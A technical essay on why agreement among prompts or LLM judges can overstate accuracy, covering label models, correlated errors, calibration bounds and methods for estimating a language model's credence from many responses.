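On the marriage task, the feature prompts did no better than asking T0++ directly. They looked better because the baseline was a classifier trained on those direct answers, which did much worse than the answers themselves. On text messages, most of the improvement came from the classifier. The feature prompts supplied most of the gain only on YouTube.

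The YouTube results therefore best support Smith and colleagues' remark that large models "know more than they realize". Yet even on YouTube, a classifier trained on labels from the original code, without T0++, scored 94.9%, so the rules were enough to produce a good classifier without a language model's knowledge of spam.

T0++ made some rules more flexible. One rule searched for variations of "check out". Everything it flagged was spam, but it found only 45% of the spam. A prompt asking whether a comment contained the words "check out" found 58%, because T0++ also answered yes for phrases with a similar meaning, but only 76% of the comments it flagged were spam.

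A vote can contradict the model's opinion. One prompt in the marriage task is a question about whether two people are family members, and the label map turns a yes into a vote against marriage. This made sense as a translation of the original rule, which searched for words such as "father" and "sister". But married couples are also family, so a correct yes about a married couple counts as a vote against their being married.

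Smith and colleagues also added the direct question, which asks the model for the label itself, as another labeler. This changed T0++'s F1 by an average of only 0.2 points across the three tasks.

Label models still combine prompts with outside knowledge. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026), three versions of a prompt produce 96 votes on each hospital discharge summary. The label model combines these votes with 15 rules based on diagnosis codes and eight text-search rules. If such an ensemble is more accurate than a prompt alone, the gain may come from the diagnosis codes.

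### Gains on newer models

Prompt ensembles can still produce large gains. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' verdicts on proofs of Olympiad-level problems with human grades. Its ensemble calls one model 12 times, five times with a general grading prompt and once with each of seven specialized prompts, for tasks such as checking the proof step by step or looking for misused theorems. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

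Naik and colleagues compared the ensemble with the best of three standard prompts on four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. They report gains of up to 9.1 points in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and the accuracy on flawed ones. However, one of their results is a gain of 9.7 points, from 75.5% to 85.2%, for Qwen3.5-35B on a dataset called ProofBench. That model's verdicts also became more repeatable, with three runs agreeing on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%.

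Naik and colleagues conclude that the smaller models had most of the necessary mathematical ability and needed better prompts to use it. But they also used human grades to tune the ensemble. A coding agent revised the prompts and the voting rule over 30 rounds to maximize accuracy on 200 graded proofs, and the researchers chose the final version using 400 more examples. This tuning used only GPT-OSS-120B, and the gains carried over to the other three models, so the ensemble isn't just fitted to one model's quirks. It may still be fitted to how strictly the graders marked, and strictness strongly affects accuracy on this task. A standard prompt that demanded step-by-step checking made models reject many correct proofs and cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points.

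Varying only the worked examples between prompts can also raise accuracy. In *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), an ensemble of prompts with one example each was right 76.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the best single prompt with five examples. Some of that gain may come from averaging out randomness, since the ensemble ran at a high temperature. At that temperature, the five-example prompt was right 64.2% of the time.

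Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RE-PRESENT*, compared changing how a question is presented with asking it again unchanged. They combined the answers of five models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. If fewer than four models agreed, they asked the question again in two new forms, once with the options reversed and once with only the two leading options. For models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy from 80.31% to 81.51%, while sampling more answers to the original version with similar compute raised it to 80.79%. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 86.67% to 87.46% with the new forms and to 87.16% with more samples. Changing the presentation helped more, but both gains were small. A single model may gain less than these ensembles of five, as GPT-3.5 did in Faghih and colleagues' test.

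Self-consistency means sampling several solutions to the same prompt and returning the most common answer, so studies of it measure the benefit of repetition alone. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Going from one sample to eight raised accuracy by 3.5 points for models that answered without extended reasoning and by 1.1 points for models that reasoned at length first. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups, and the reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors to begin with.

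Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability the model gave to its answer. Across 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, none beat a plain majority vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues got a similar result with a learned rule for choosing which model to trust. On disputed questions, the rule was right 54.7% of the time for the smaller models, compared with 54.9% for combining the models' probabilities. For the larger models, the figures were 52.6% and 53.1%.

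Voting sometimes doesn't help. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that the gains on modern models level off early and sometimes turn into losses as the number of samples grows. In *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025), voting improved accuracy on arithmetic when the model could write out the steps, but not when it had to answer without them.

Voting can also make many individual answers worse even when average accuracy rises slightly. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), voting turned correct answers into wrong ones on 3% to 10.5% of mathematics prompts, depending on the experiment. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' expected accuracy on most hard science problems. When a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return that answer.

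A change of format can have a far larger effect than voting. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), writing the prompt twice raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on one specially designed task from 21.33% to 97.33%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) separates the effect of format from that of voting, but in a test of only 16 questions. A better template, four worked examples and a new temperature raised a very small model's score from one correct answer to five, and voting then raised it to six.

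### Which gains could bear on credence

The same increase in accuracy can mean different things for an estimate of the model's credence, depending on its source:

| Source of gain | Example | Could it bear on the model's credence? |
|---|---|---|
| Better format | GPT-J on CB: 25.0 to 83.3 | Yes, if the old format distorted the model's answer. If the new format makes the model work out a new answer, its credence may have changed. |
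| Less noise | GPT-J by majority vote on 13 benchmarks: 2.2 points on average | Yes. Averaging out accidents of wording or sampling gives a clearer view of the model's leaning, right or wrong. |
| Learned weights | GPT-J on RTE: 66.0 to 75.1 | Possibly, if the weights favour prompts that reflect the model's leaning. They may instead favour prompts that match the truth. |
| Added human knowledge | T0++ on YouTube spam: 55.6 to 92.0 | Very little. People chose the features and decided what each answer implied. |
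| Separate classifier | T0++ on text messages: 34.0 to 83.2 | No. The final answer comes from another model. |

Format is the hardest source to interpret, and it produced most of the gain in *Ask Me Anything*. Calibration raises GPT-J's score on CB from 22.0 to 58.9, plausibly because a preference for certain words had been hiding the model's credence in the statement. When the model writes background before answering a WebQs question, it may not have leaned towards any answer until then. The accuracy figures can't distinguish between these two cases.

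## What agreement between prompts of one model can identify

A label model's equations hold for any hidden variable that explains the agreement between votes. When every vote comes from one language model, an obvious candidate is that language model's leaning, *B*. A researcher may then recover *B* and report it as the true answer, *Y*.

### A chain from the true answer to the votes

An invented example shows how much this mistake can matter. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. The true answer influences the model's leaning, because the model learned from text that is mostly accurate. The leaning then influences every vote:

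*Y* → *B* → votes

Let *B* match *Y* on 70% of the questions, whether the true answer is yes or no. Each prompt reports *B* 90% of the time. Accidents of wording reverse the answer the other 10% of the time, independently for each prompt. A vote is right if the prompt reports a correct leaning or reverses a wrong one, so each prompt's accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

The votes are conditionally independent given *B*, but not given *Y*. Once we know *B*, one vote gives no further information about another. If we know only that the true answer is yes, the chance that a given prompt votes no is 34%. But if another prompt has already voted no, the model probably leans no, and the chance rises to 74%.

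### What the label model recovers

Two prompts agree when both report *B* or both reverse it, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Subtracting the 0.18 rate of disagreement gives a mean product of 0.64 for every pair of prompts. The three-labeler equations then give *a* = 0.8 for each prompt, or an accuracy of 90%. This is how often each prompt reports *B*, but it is 24 points higher than how often the prompt is right.

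Adding prompts widens the gap between the accuracy that the label model implies and the accuracy that a benchmark would measure:

| Prompts | Majority vote's accuracy according to the label model | Actual accuracy | Accuracy if the same 66% prompts erred independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 69.9% | 81.6% |

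More prompts bring the majority vote closer to *B*, but *B* is wrong on 30% of the questions, so no number of prompts can raise the accuracy above 70%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the accuracy would approach 100% as more prompts were added.

The label model's probabilities are even more misleading than its estimated accuracies. When three prompts agree, Bayes' rule with those accuracies gives their answer a probability of 0.729/(0.729 + 0.001), or 99.9%. This is the correct probability that the language model leans towards the answer, but the answer is right only 69.9% of the time. The prompts would agree on about 730 of 1,000 questions, and about 219 of those answers would be wrong, whereas the label model implies one error. When the prompts split two to one, the label model gives the majority's answer a probability of 90%, but that answer is right only 66% of the time.

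Collecting more votes would not reveal the problem, because the votes don't depend on how often *B* is right. Suppose *B* matched *Y* on only half the questions, as it would if the model knew nothing about the subject. The model would still lean yes half the time, and each prompt's vote would still match *B* 90% of the time. Every pattern of votes would be as common as before, so the label model would still estimate each prompt's accuracy at 90%. The estimate would be the same if *B* were always right, and in that case it would be correct.

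The same label model works well for estimating *B*. It correctly estimates how accurately each prompt's answers reflect the leaning, and the majority vote of three prompts recovers the leaning on 97.2% of the questions. But this depends on the example's assumption that the prompts share nothing except *B*. Real prompts may also share a format that pushes the model towards one answer, as the worked examples did in *Confidently Wrong*. If every prompt in an ensemble had that format, the label model would recover the answer the model tends to give under it, which may be neither *Y* nor *B*.

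### Dependence that no test on the votes can find

Some label models look for dependence between labelers and correct for it. This does not help in the example, because the label model recovers *B*, and the prompts are independent given *B*. Arora and colleagues' algorithm, for instance, would find no links between the prompts. That result is correct for *B*, but the researcher would be wrong to read it as a finding about *Y*.

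*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) addresses shared errors more directly. One motivating case was a competition to detect DNA mutations, with more than 100 classifiers from laboratories around the world. Groups of these classifiers made similar mistakes, so Jaffe and colleagues put a layer of hidden variables between the true label *Y* and the classifiers. They interpret each hidden variable as an unobserved "teacher" and the classifiers that depend on it as perturbed copies of it. The teachers err independently given *Y*, but classifiers with the same teacher share its errors.

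To find the groups, they compare covariances, which measure how strongly two classifiers' votes vary together. For classifiers *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*, they compute

*r*ᵢⱼ*r*ₖₗ − *r*ᵢₗ*r*ₖⱼ

where *r*ᵢⱼ is the covariance between *i* and *j*. If a single hidden variable explains all four classifiers' agreement, the result is zero. If *i* and *j* share a teacher and the other two have teachers of their own, the result is usually not zero. Adding up the sizes of these results over many sets of four gives each pair a score, and a high score suggests a shared teacher.

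In the invented example, the covariance between any two prompts is 0.64, so the result for every set of four prompts is 0.64 × 0.64 − 0.64 × 0.64 = 0, and every pair scores zero. The test has no groups to compare because all the prompts have the same teacher. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit when they point out that a model with one teacher is the same as the Dawid–Skene model if the teacher is *Y* itself. We can't tell from the votes whether the teacher is *Y* or is right 70% of the time.

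Comparing answers from several models can identify how often their leanings are right, which agreement within one model cannot, provided that the models' errors are independent. Suppose three language models each have a leaning that is right on 70% of the questions, with independent errors. Each model answers several prompts, and each answer matches the model's leaning 90% of the time. Prompts to the same model then agree on 82% of the questions, but prompts to different models agree on only 55.1%. The mean product between models is 0.1024, which gives *a* = 0.32 and the correct accuracy of 66% for each prompt. Dividing 0.32 by the 0.8 found within each model gives 0.4, which corresponds to leanings that are right 70% of the time.

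### Prompts that draw on different evidence

The chain assumes that the model leans towards an answer before it reads any prompt, and that the prompts only reveal this leaning. But many prompts also make the model work out an answer. Suppose the question is whether 1,147 is divisible by 31. One prompt asks the model to do the long division, another asks it to multiply 31 by 37, and a third asks it to subtract 930, which is 31 × 30, and check whether 31 divides what is left. The model may have no leaning until it has done one of these calculations. A slip in the division has no obvious connection to a slip in the multiplication, so if all three calculations support divisibility, the best explanation is that 31 does divide 1,147.

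The case for treating the recovered variable as the true answer is strongest when the prompts lead the model to use different evidence, because no single leaning then accounts for their agreement. In Jaffe and colleagues' model, each prompt then has its own teacher, and the model reduces to Dawid and Skene's, with *Y* as the hidden variable. Smith and colleagues' feature prompts come closer to this than rewordings do, because a model can report separate features of a comment without leaning towards "spam" or "not spam". Naik and colleagues' specialized prompts for checking proofs also come closer, for the same reason.

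Rewordings of a factual question are at the other extreme. If a misconception is common in the training text, the model has probably learned it, and rewording the question does not provide new evidence. Many ensembles fall in between. In *Ask Me Anything*, for example, the model reads the same passage under every prompt chain and can misread it the same way each time.

Shared errors alone do not prove that the prompts share a leaning, because differences in difficulty between questions can also produce them. Suppose two prompts are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of a benchmark and 50% of the time on the hard half, with independent errors within each half. Each prompt has an overall error rate of 30%, so if their errors were independent over the whole benchmark, both would be wrong on 9% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 13%, and the correlation of 0.19 between their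 errors comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

### How often errors coincide

Arora and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how much their prompts' errors overlapped. The index is the number of questions both prompts get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. Two prompts with independent errors and 60% accuracy each would have an overlap of 25%. The measured overlap was about 40%. In the invented chain it would be 58%, so the real overlap fell between what independent errors and a single shared leaning would produce.

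An overlap of 40% in errors is enough to make a label model overestimate accuracy. If three yes-or-no prompts were each 60% accurate, and both prompts in each pair were wrong on 40% of the questions that at least one got wrong, each pair would agree on about 66% of all questions. The three-labeler equations would then give each prompt an accuracy of 78%.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compare prompts and models more directly. They had five small open models, each from a different family, judge which of two responses was better. One prompt asked for a direct choice, and the other asked for a rating of each response, from which a choice followed. A pair of judges from the same family was therefore one model under two prompts. If a model's answers to both prompts reflected a single leaning, their errors should be more closely correlated than those of different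 models.

On UltraFeedback, a set of human-preference-style comparisons, correlation within a family was higher by 0.19. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, it was lower by 0.078. Random variation in how the prompts measure a leaning can't easily explain the RewardBench result, because it would weaken the correlations between models too. For these small models and two rather different prompts, the chain is plausible on UltraFeedback but doubtful on RewardBench.

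Errors also coincide between models. If they were independent, using several models would solve the identification problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label for each pair was the most common answer among 100 people.

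The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine voters would count as nine if their errors were uncorrelated and as one if their errors were identical. The nine models counted as 2.18. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as fewer than 2.6.

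All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. They were unanimous on 319 items, so their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8%. The Dawid–Skene model did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%.

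Difficulty explains only part of this. Kohli used disagreement among human annotators to sort the items into three levels of difficulty, then simulated models that erred independently within each level. The simulated models' majority vote was right about 94% of the time. Measured this way, difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the gap between independent voting and the actual result, or 13.5% with ten levels. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find difficult, and on contested items the most common human answer may be a matter of preference. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

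Changing the prompt made little difference. Rewording it, reordering the labels and raising the temperature each left the panel at between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Each change applied to all nine models at once, so the result measures whether rewording makes different models more independent. It does not measure how closely one model's answers to two prompts agree.

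Newer models from different companies may share even more of their errors. On 400 RewardBench comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, close to the 0.60 between two prompts in the invented chain, where every vote comes from one leaning. Each of the three models was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for the small open models hardly changed the average correlation between frontier models on RewardBench.

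A panel can be accurate even if it has few effective votes. The three frontier models counted as only 1.41 votes, but their majority was right on 93.3% of the comparisons. A panel of 11 frontier and open models counted as 3.83 votes and was right on 91.5%. The effective number measures how much agreement adds to a single vote. The important consequence for a label model is that agreement between different companies' models can come from a shared misconception, just as agreement between prompts can.

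### Modelling the shared errors

Some label models allow for such errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model in which each pair of labelers has a coupling, a number for how much more or less likely the two are to vote yes together than the true label alone would make them. If the couplings are the same for both labels, the best aggregator is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for redundant agreement, but if they depend on the label, it also needs a term for each pair of votes.

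In one of their theoretical cases, every labeler votes yes half the time whatever the true answer, so a single vote gives no information about it. But the labelers tend to agree with one another only when the true answer is yes. Strong agreement, whether on yes or on no, is therefore evidence for yes. With enough labelers, an aggregator that uses this evidence makes almost no errors, while one that assumes conditional independence gets no information from the votes.

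With six language models as labelers, the version with label-dependent couplings was right 90% of the time about whether a passage answered a question, compared with 80% for majority vote. The figures were 79% and 69% for detecting toxic comments, and 68% and 60% for checking summaries. Balasubramanian and colleagues also criticize the grouping approach of Jaffe and colleagues, arguing that language models rarely fall into neat groups because they share training text, designs and prompt templates in overlapping ways.

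These gains show that couplings can improve on conditional independence when the labelers are different models, but they don't show what the hidden variable is when the labelers are prompts to one model. In the invented chain, all three prompts vote yes on 36.5% of the questions and all three vote no on another 36.5%, while each of the other six patterns occurs on 4.5%. A label model with a hidden answer and no couplings reproduces these frequencies exactly, and so does an Ising model with three equal couplings and no hidden answer. We therefore can't tell from the votes which model is right.

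*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) allows for several hidden variables at once. It combines scores from language models that act as judges, and it assumes that the scores reflect both the true quality of a response and confounders, which are other features of the response that sway many judges together, such as its length. Like the algorithm in *Ask Me Anything*, CARE starts from an inverse covariance matrix. It splits this matrix into direct links between particular judges and the influence of a few hidden factors.

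The mathematics can separate the factors under certain conditions, including that they are independent of one another and affect the judges in sufficiently different ways, but it cannot identify which factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the strongest shared factor, reasoning that quality affects all judges while confounders are usually weaker or affect only some. They also offer an alternative in which the researcher picks the factor that best matches human ratings of a small anchor set of responses. Another option is to prefer a factor that affects the judges about equally.

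Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks, with 11 to 20 models as judges. It had the lowest average error on all six benchmarks that ask for a numerical score. Its largest improvement over majority vote was 26.8%, on UltraFeedback, but averaging the scores achieved most of that. CARE's error there was about 9% lower than the simple average's.

One of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of the other six benchmarks, which ask for a category or a preference. But the better version varied between benchmarks, and a user without labels would not know which to trust. CARE-SVD, which uses only correlations between pairs of judges, did worse than majority vote on three of the six. On one of these, a set of preferences between forum replies, it was right 54.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for majority vote and 69.5% for CARE-Tensor, which uses three groups of judges.

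The confounders CARE finds are at least partly recognizable. On a set of peer reviews, one had a 0.49 correlation with review length. CARE's scores also changed less than those of the other methods when the researchers added a fake citation to a response. Kohli argues that methods of this kind can't overcome strongly correlated errors, but did not include CARE in the comparison.

For prompts to one model, CARE's default rule is risky because the strongest factor that rewordings share is likely to be the model's leaning, which the rule would treat as quality. An anchor set would help if the votes contained a separate signal of the truth, perhaps because some prompts drew on different evidence. In the pure chain there is only one factor to choose, so the human ratings could show that it is right just 70% of the time but could not improve it.

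### What outside labels add

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that votes establish little without assumptions about the errors. They consider several designs, including one in which a researcher asks one model interchangeable versions of a question and counts the yes votes. They allow the errors to depend on each other in any way, and ask what can be inferred from the counts about *θ*, the share of items whose true answer is yes.

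Let *p*(*s*) be the share of items that receive *s* yes votes. These items are a mixture of those whose true answer is yes and those whose true answer is no, so

*p*(*s*) = (1 − *θ*)*q*₀(*s*) + *θq*₁(*s*)

where *q*₁(*s*) is the probability of *s* yes votes when the true answer is yes, and *q*₀(*s*) is the probability when it is no. The researcher observes only the left-hand side. Now set *q*₀ and *q*₁ both equal to *p*. The right-hand side becomes (1 − *θ*)*p*(*s*) + *θp*(*s*), which equals *p*(*s*) for every value of *θ*. The counts are therefore compatible with any share of true positives from 0% to 100%.

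If the two distributions are equal, the votes are independent of the truth. This need not be true of any real model. The proof shows only that the votes alone cannot rule it out, however many there are. In the invented chain, this is the case where *B* is right half the time.

Assuming that true claims tend to receive at least as many yes votes as false ones does not rule out *q*₀ = *q*₁ = *p*, because "at least as many" permits equality. Dawid and Skene's model avoids this problem by assuming conditional independence given the true answer. Chen and colleagues decline to make that assumption because prompts to one model may share systematic errors.

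They obtain information about *θ* from calibration instead, which means checking the votes against known answers on a separate sample. Suppose the check shows that prompts vote yes at least a fraction *a* of the time when the true answer is yes, and no at least a fraction *b* of the time when it is no. Let *w* be the overall share of yes votes. Items whose true answer is yes contribute at least *θa* to this share, so *θ* can be no larger than *w*/*a*. The same argument applied to the no votes gives a lower limit:

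1 − (1 − *w*)/*b* ≤ *θ* ≤ *w*/*a*

A change to the invented example shows what calibration contributes. If the true answer is yes for 80% of the questions and everything else stays the same, the model leans yes on 62% of the questions, and 59.6% of the votes are yes. A label model that estimates the class balance would return 62%. If a researcher used the label model's figure of 90% as the value of *a* and *b*, the limits on *θ* would be 55% and 66%, which exclude the true share. With the actual accuracy of 66%, the limits are 39% and 90%, which are much wider but include the true share.

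Using the whole distribution of vote counts, not only the average, can tighten the limits. Items whose true answer is yes can't have received more yes votes than the items with the highest counts, which rules out some values of *θ*. In a simulation with five prompts and a true share of 65%, Chen and colleagues found that using the whole distribution narrowed the limits from 38–81% to 48–78%.

They also applied the method to 1,000 responses that experts had classified as toxic or not, using GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude-2 as labelers. The true share of toxic responses was 65.0%. After allowing for uncertainty in the calibration, they obtained limits on this share of 46.8% and 74.4%, both determined by GPT-4, the most accurate of the three. When they used only the number of votes for each response, and not which model cast them, the limits widened to 30.8% and 78.8%. They calculated the calibration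 and the voting rates from the same 1,000 responses, so a stricter test would use separate samples.

These limits apply to the share of true positives, not to individual items. A small labeled sample can also show whether a label model's confidence is justified. In the original chain, a researcher who checked 50 unanimous answers would expect to find about 15 errors, while the label model implies fewer than one. That result would rule out treating 99.9% as the probability that an answer is true, but it would not identify the cause, since a shared leaning, a shared format or faulty gold labels could each produce such errors.

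The proof also applies to the model's leaning, *B*. If we replace *Y* with *B* in the equation, the counts are compatible with any share of questions on which the model leans yes. In the chain, the label model recovers *B* only because we assumed that the votes are independent given *B*. We can't test that assumption with gold labels, because they are evidence about *Y*. Calibrating votes as reports of *B* requires separate evidence about the model's leaning, such as held-out responses.

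## Treating the model's credence as the quantity to be estimated

A researcher can estimate a model's credence with the same kind of statistical model that weak supervision uses, by treating the hidden variable as a belief instead of a true label. The responses should then be consistent with that belief, rather than right or wrong about a label. For example, a model with 30% credence in a claim should report something near 30%, decline a bet on the claim at even odds and accept one that pays ten to one.

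### Reading a credence from one prompt

The simplest proposals use a single prompt and the probabilities the model gives to possible replies. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence in a claim by how readily the model agrees when asked whether the claim is true. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.50 to "yes", 0.10 to other ways of agreeing, 0.10 to "no" and 0.05 to other ways of disagreeing. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that do neither, such as a refusal to discuss the matter.

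The probability of "yes" alone would understate the credence, because the model can agree in other words. Adding the other words gives 0.60, which is still too low because refusals take up some of the probability without counting against the claim. Hofweber and colleagues therefore divide the probability of assent by the probability of assent or dissent:

credence = assent / (assent + dissent) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80

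For practical use, they suggest an approximation that counts only "yes" and "no". Here it gives 0.50/0.60, or 0.83.

Keeling and Street consider the same three formulas and reject them all. They call each one a bridge principle, because it links the probabilities of words to credences in claims. They object to the ratio because it leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the claim. They see no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably".

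Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out such hedges. A model should call itself certain only when its credence is high, and researchers can't test this fairly if the hedges already count towards the credence. That is a good reason to exclude them, but under this definition the ratio still depends on the wording of the question.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that when a model is asked the same question repeatedly, the share of samples giving an answer equals the model's credence only under an extra assumption. Someone who is 70% sure of rain may say "rain" every time she is asked for her best guess. The paper also notes that a credence applies to a question however it is worded, so if an estimate changes between two paraphrases, it can't be right for both.

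Matta and colleagues compared confidence across two paraphrases of each of 1,500 facts, sampling 16 answers per paraphrase. The confidence they computed from the samples differed between paraphrases by 0.163 on average. Some of this difference is sampling noise. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time under both wordings, two sets of 16 samples would still differ by about 0.13 on average. When the model stated its confidence directly, the difference was only 0.025, but the stated figures were nearly always close to certainty and so had little room to vary.

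The sampling temperature changes the shares too. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, as the least arbitrary choice. Using many prompts avoids privileging one wording, but it doesn't meet their demand for a separate argument that the result reflects a credence. Many prompts also make it possible to check an estimate made from some of the responses against the others, which a single prompt doesn't allow.

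### One belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder treat every response as noisy evidence of one hidden number, *z*, which lies between 0 and 1 and plays the part of the credence *c*. They tested nine models, ranging from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** The model reads a patient's age, medical history and other details from a US health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
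- **Werewolf.** The model reads the transcript of a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- **Social science experiments.** The model reads the materials shown to two groups of participants. The unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in the first group.

For each case they collected 16 responses at a temperature of 1. The prompts ask for reasoning before the answer.

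| Kind of response | Number | Example from kidney screening |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Five-way judgement | 2 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Plain decision | 1 | Screen the patient or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 10% |
| Bet | 4 | Gain 9 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
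| Decision with error costs | 4 | Missing a case is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples pose the same problem. A bet that gains 9 points or loses 1 breaks even when the probability is 10%, and the penalties for errors imply the same cut-off. Each framing also has versions with cut-offs of 5%, 20% and 33.3%, so Smolin and Wilder can separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the wording.

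### The response equations

An equation for each response says how it depends on *z*. The numerical report follows a beta distribution, a bell-like or skewed curve over the numbers from 0 to 1:

report ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*)

The mean of this distribution is *z*, and a larger *φ* means that the reports cluster more tightly around it. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation uses log-odds, where logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*):

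logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0

Each decision prompt has its own *α* and *β*. Together they set a threshold, the belief at which the model is equally likely to choose yes or no. *β* also determines how sharply the model's choices change around that threshold. Suppose a screening prompt has a threshold of 10% and a *β* of 3. A model with a belief of 5% would then recommend screening about 10% of the time, and a model with a belief of 20% would recommend it about 92% of the time. The five-way judgements follow a similar equation with four cut-offs.

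Decisions alone don't determine the scale of *z*. If we doubled every logit(*z*) and halved every *β*, the predicted decisions would stay the same. The numerical report fixes the scale, because its mean has to equal *z*. But this makes the report correct on average by definition. If a model acted on a belief of 10% while habitually reporting 30%, the fitted *z* would be 30%, and a correctly applied cut-off of 10% would look like a cut-off of 30%. We therefore couldn't tell from the fit whether the model had inflated its report or misapplied the cut-off.

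Requiring *β* to be positive means that a yes must become more likely as the belief rises. For example, a doctor who screens patients at 10% and 60% risk but not at 30% is not acting on the risk. Smolin and Wilder take this condition from Yamin and colleagues, who derive it for agents that approximately maximize expected utility.

Without some such restriction, a good fit would mean little. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can form 8,192 patterns, and a single number *z* could encode any of them if each pattern had its own value. If every decision has a fixed threshold and there is no noise, a rising belief can produce at most 14 patterns, because each decision switches from no to yes only once.

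### Predicting held-out responses

Smolin and Wilder fit the equations to about two thirds of the cases and test them on a fifth. For each test case, they infer *z* from the three probability judgements and use it to predict the 13 decisions. They also infer *z* from the decisions to predict the judgements.

They score the predictions by concordance and *R*². Concordance is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *R*² is the share of the variation between cases that the predictions explain. For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and *R*² between 60% and 90%. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

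In this test, the fitting had already used examples of each prompt. A harder version gives all the framings the same *α* and *β* and puts the instructed cut-off, *τ*, into the equation:

logit Pr(yes) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

Smolin and Wilder could then fit the equation to thresholds and error costs and use it to predict bets, or fit it to two domains and predict the third. For the most capable models, the rankings remained almost perfect and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when both the framing and the domain were new. Weaker models became much harder to predict. A belief that can be used to predict an unfamiliar kind of choice is more useful than one that only summarizes correlations between familiar prompts.

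One hidden number per case appears to be enough for these tasks. Smolin and Wilder tried using two, and separately tried more flexible response curves. Neither change noticeably improved the predictions.

For the best models, one direct question was also nearly enough. The stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other responses combined. If the other responses had a combined concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would exceed 0.86. An ensemble therefore adds little to the measurement of these models' beliefs, though researchers needed the other responses to find out that the direct answer was reliable. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary.

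The fitted thresholds also show whether a model follows its instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed cut-offs. Weaker models' thresholds varied between framings that should have been equivalent, and these models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to make the matching decision. This could be a form of risk aversion. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, but not as probabilities that they apply consistently.

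### Information that the belief leaves out

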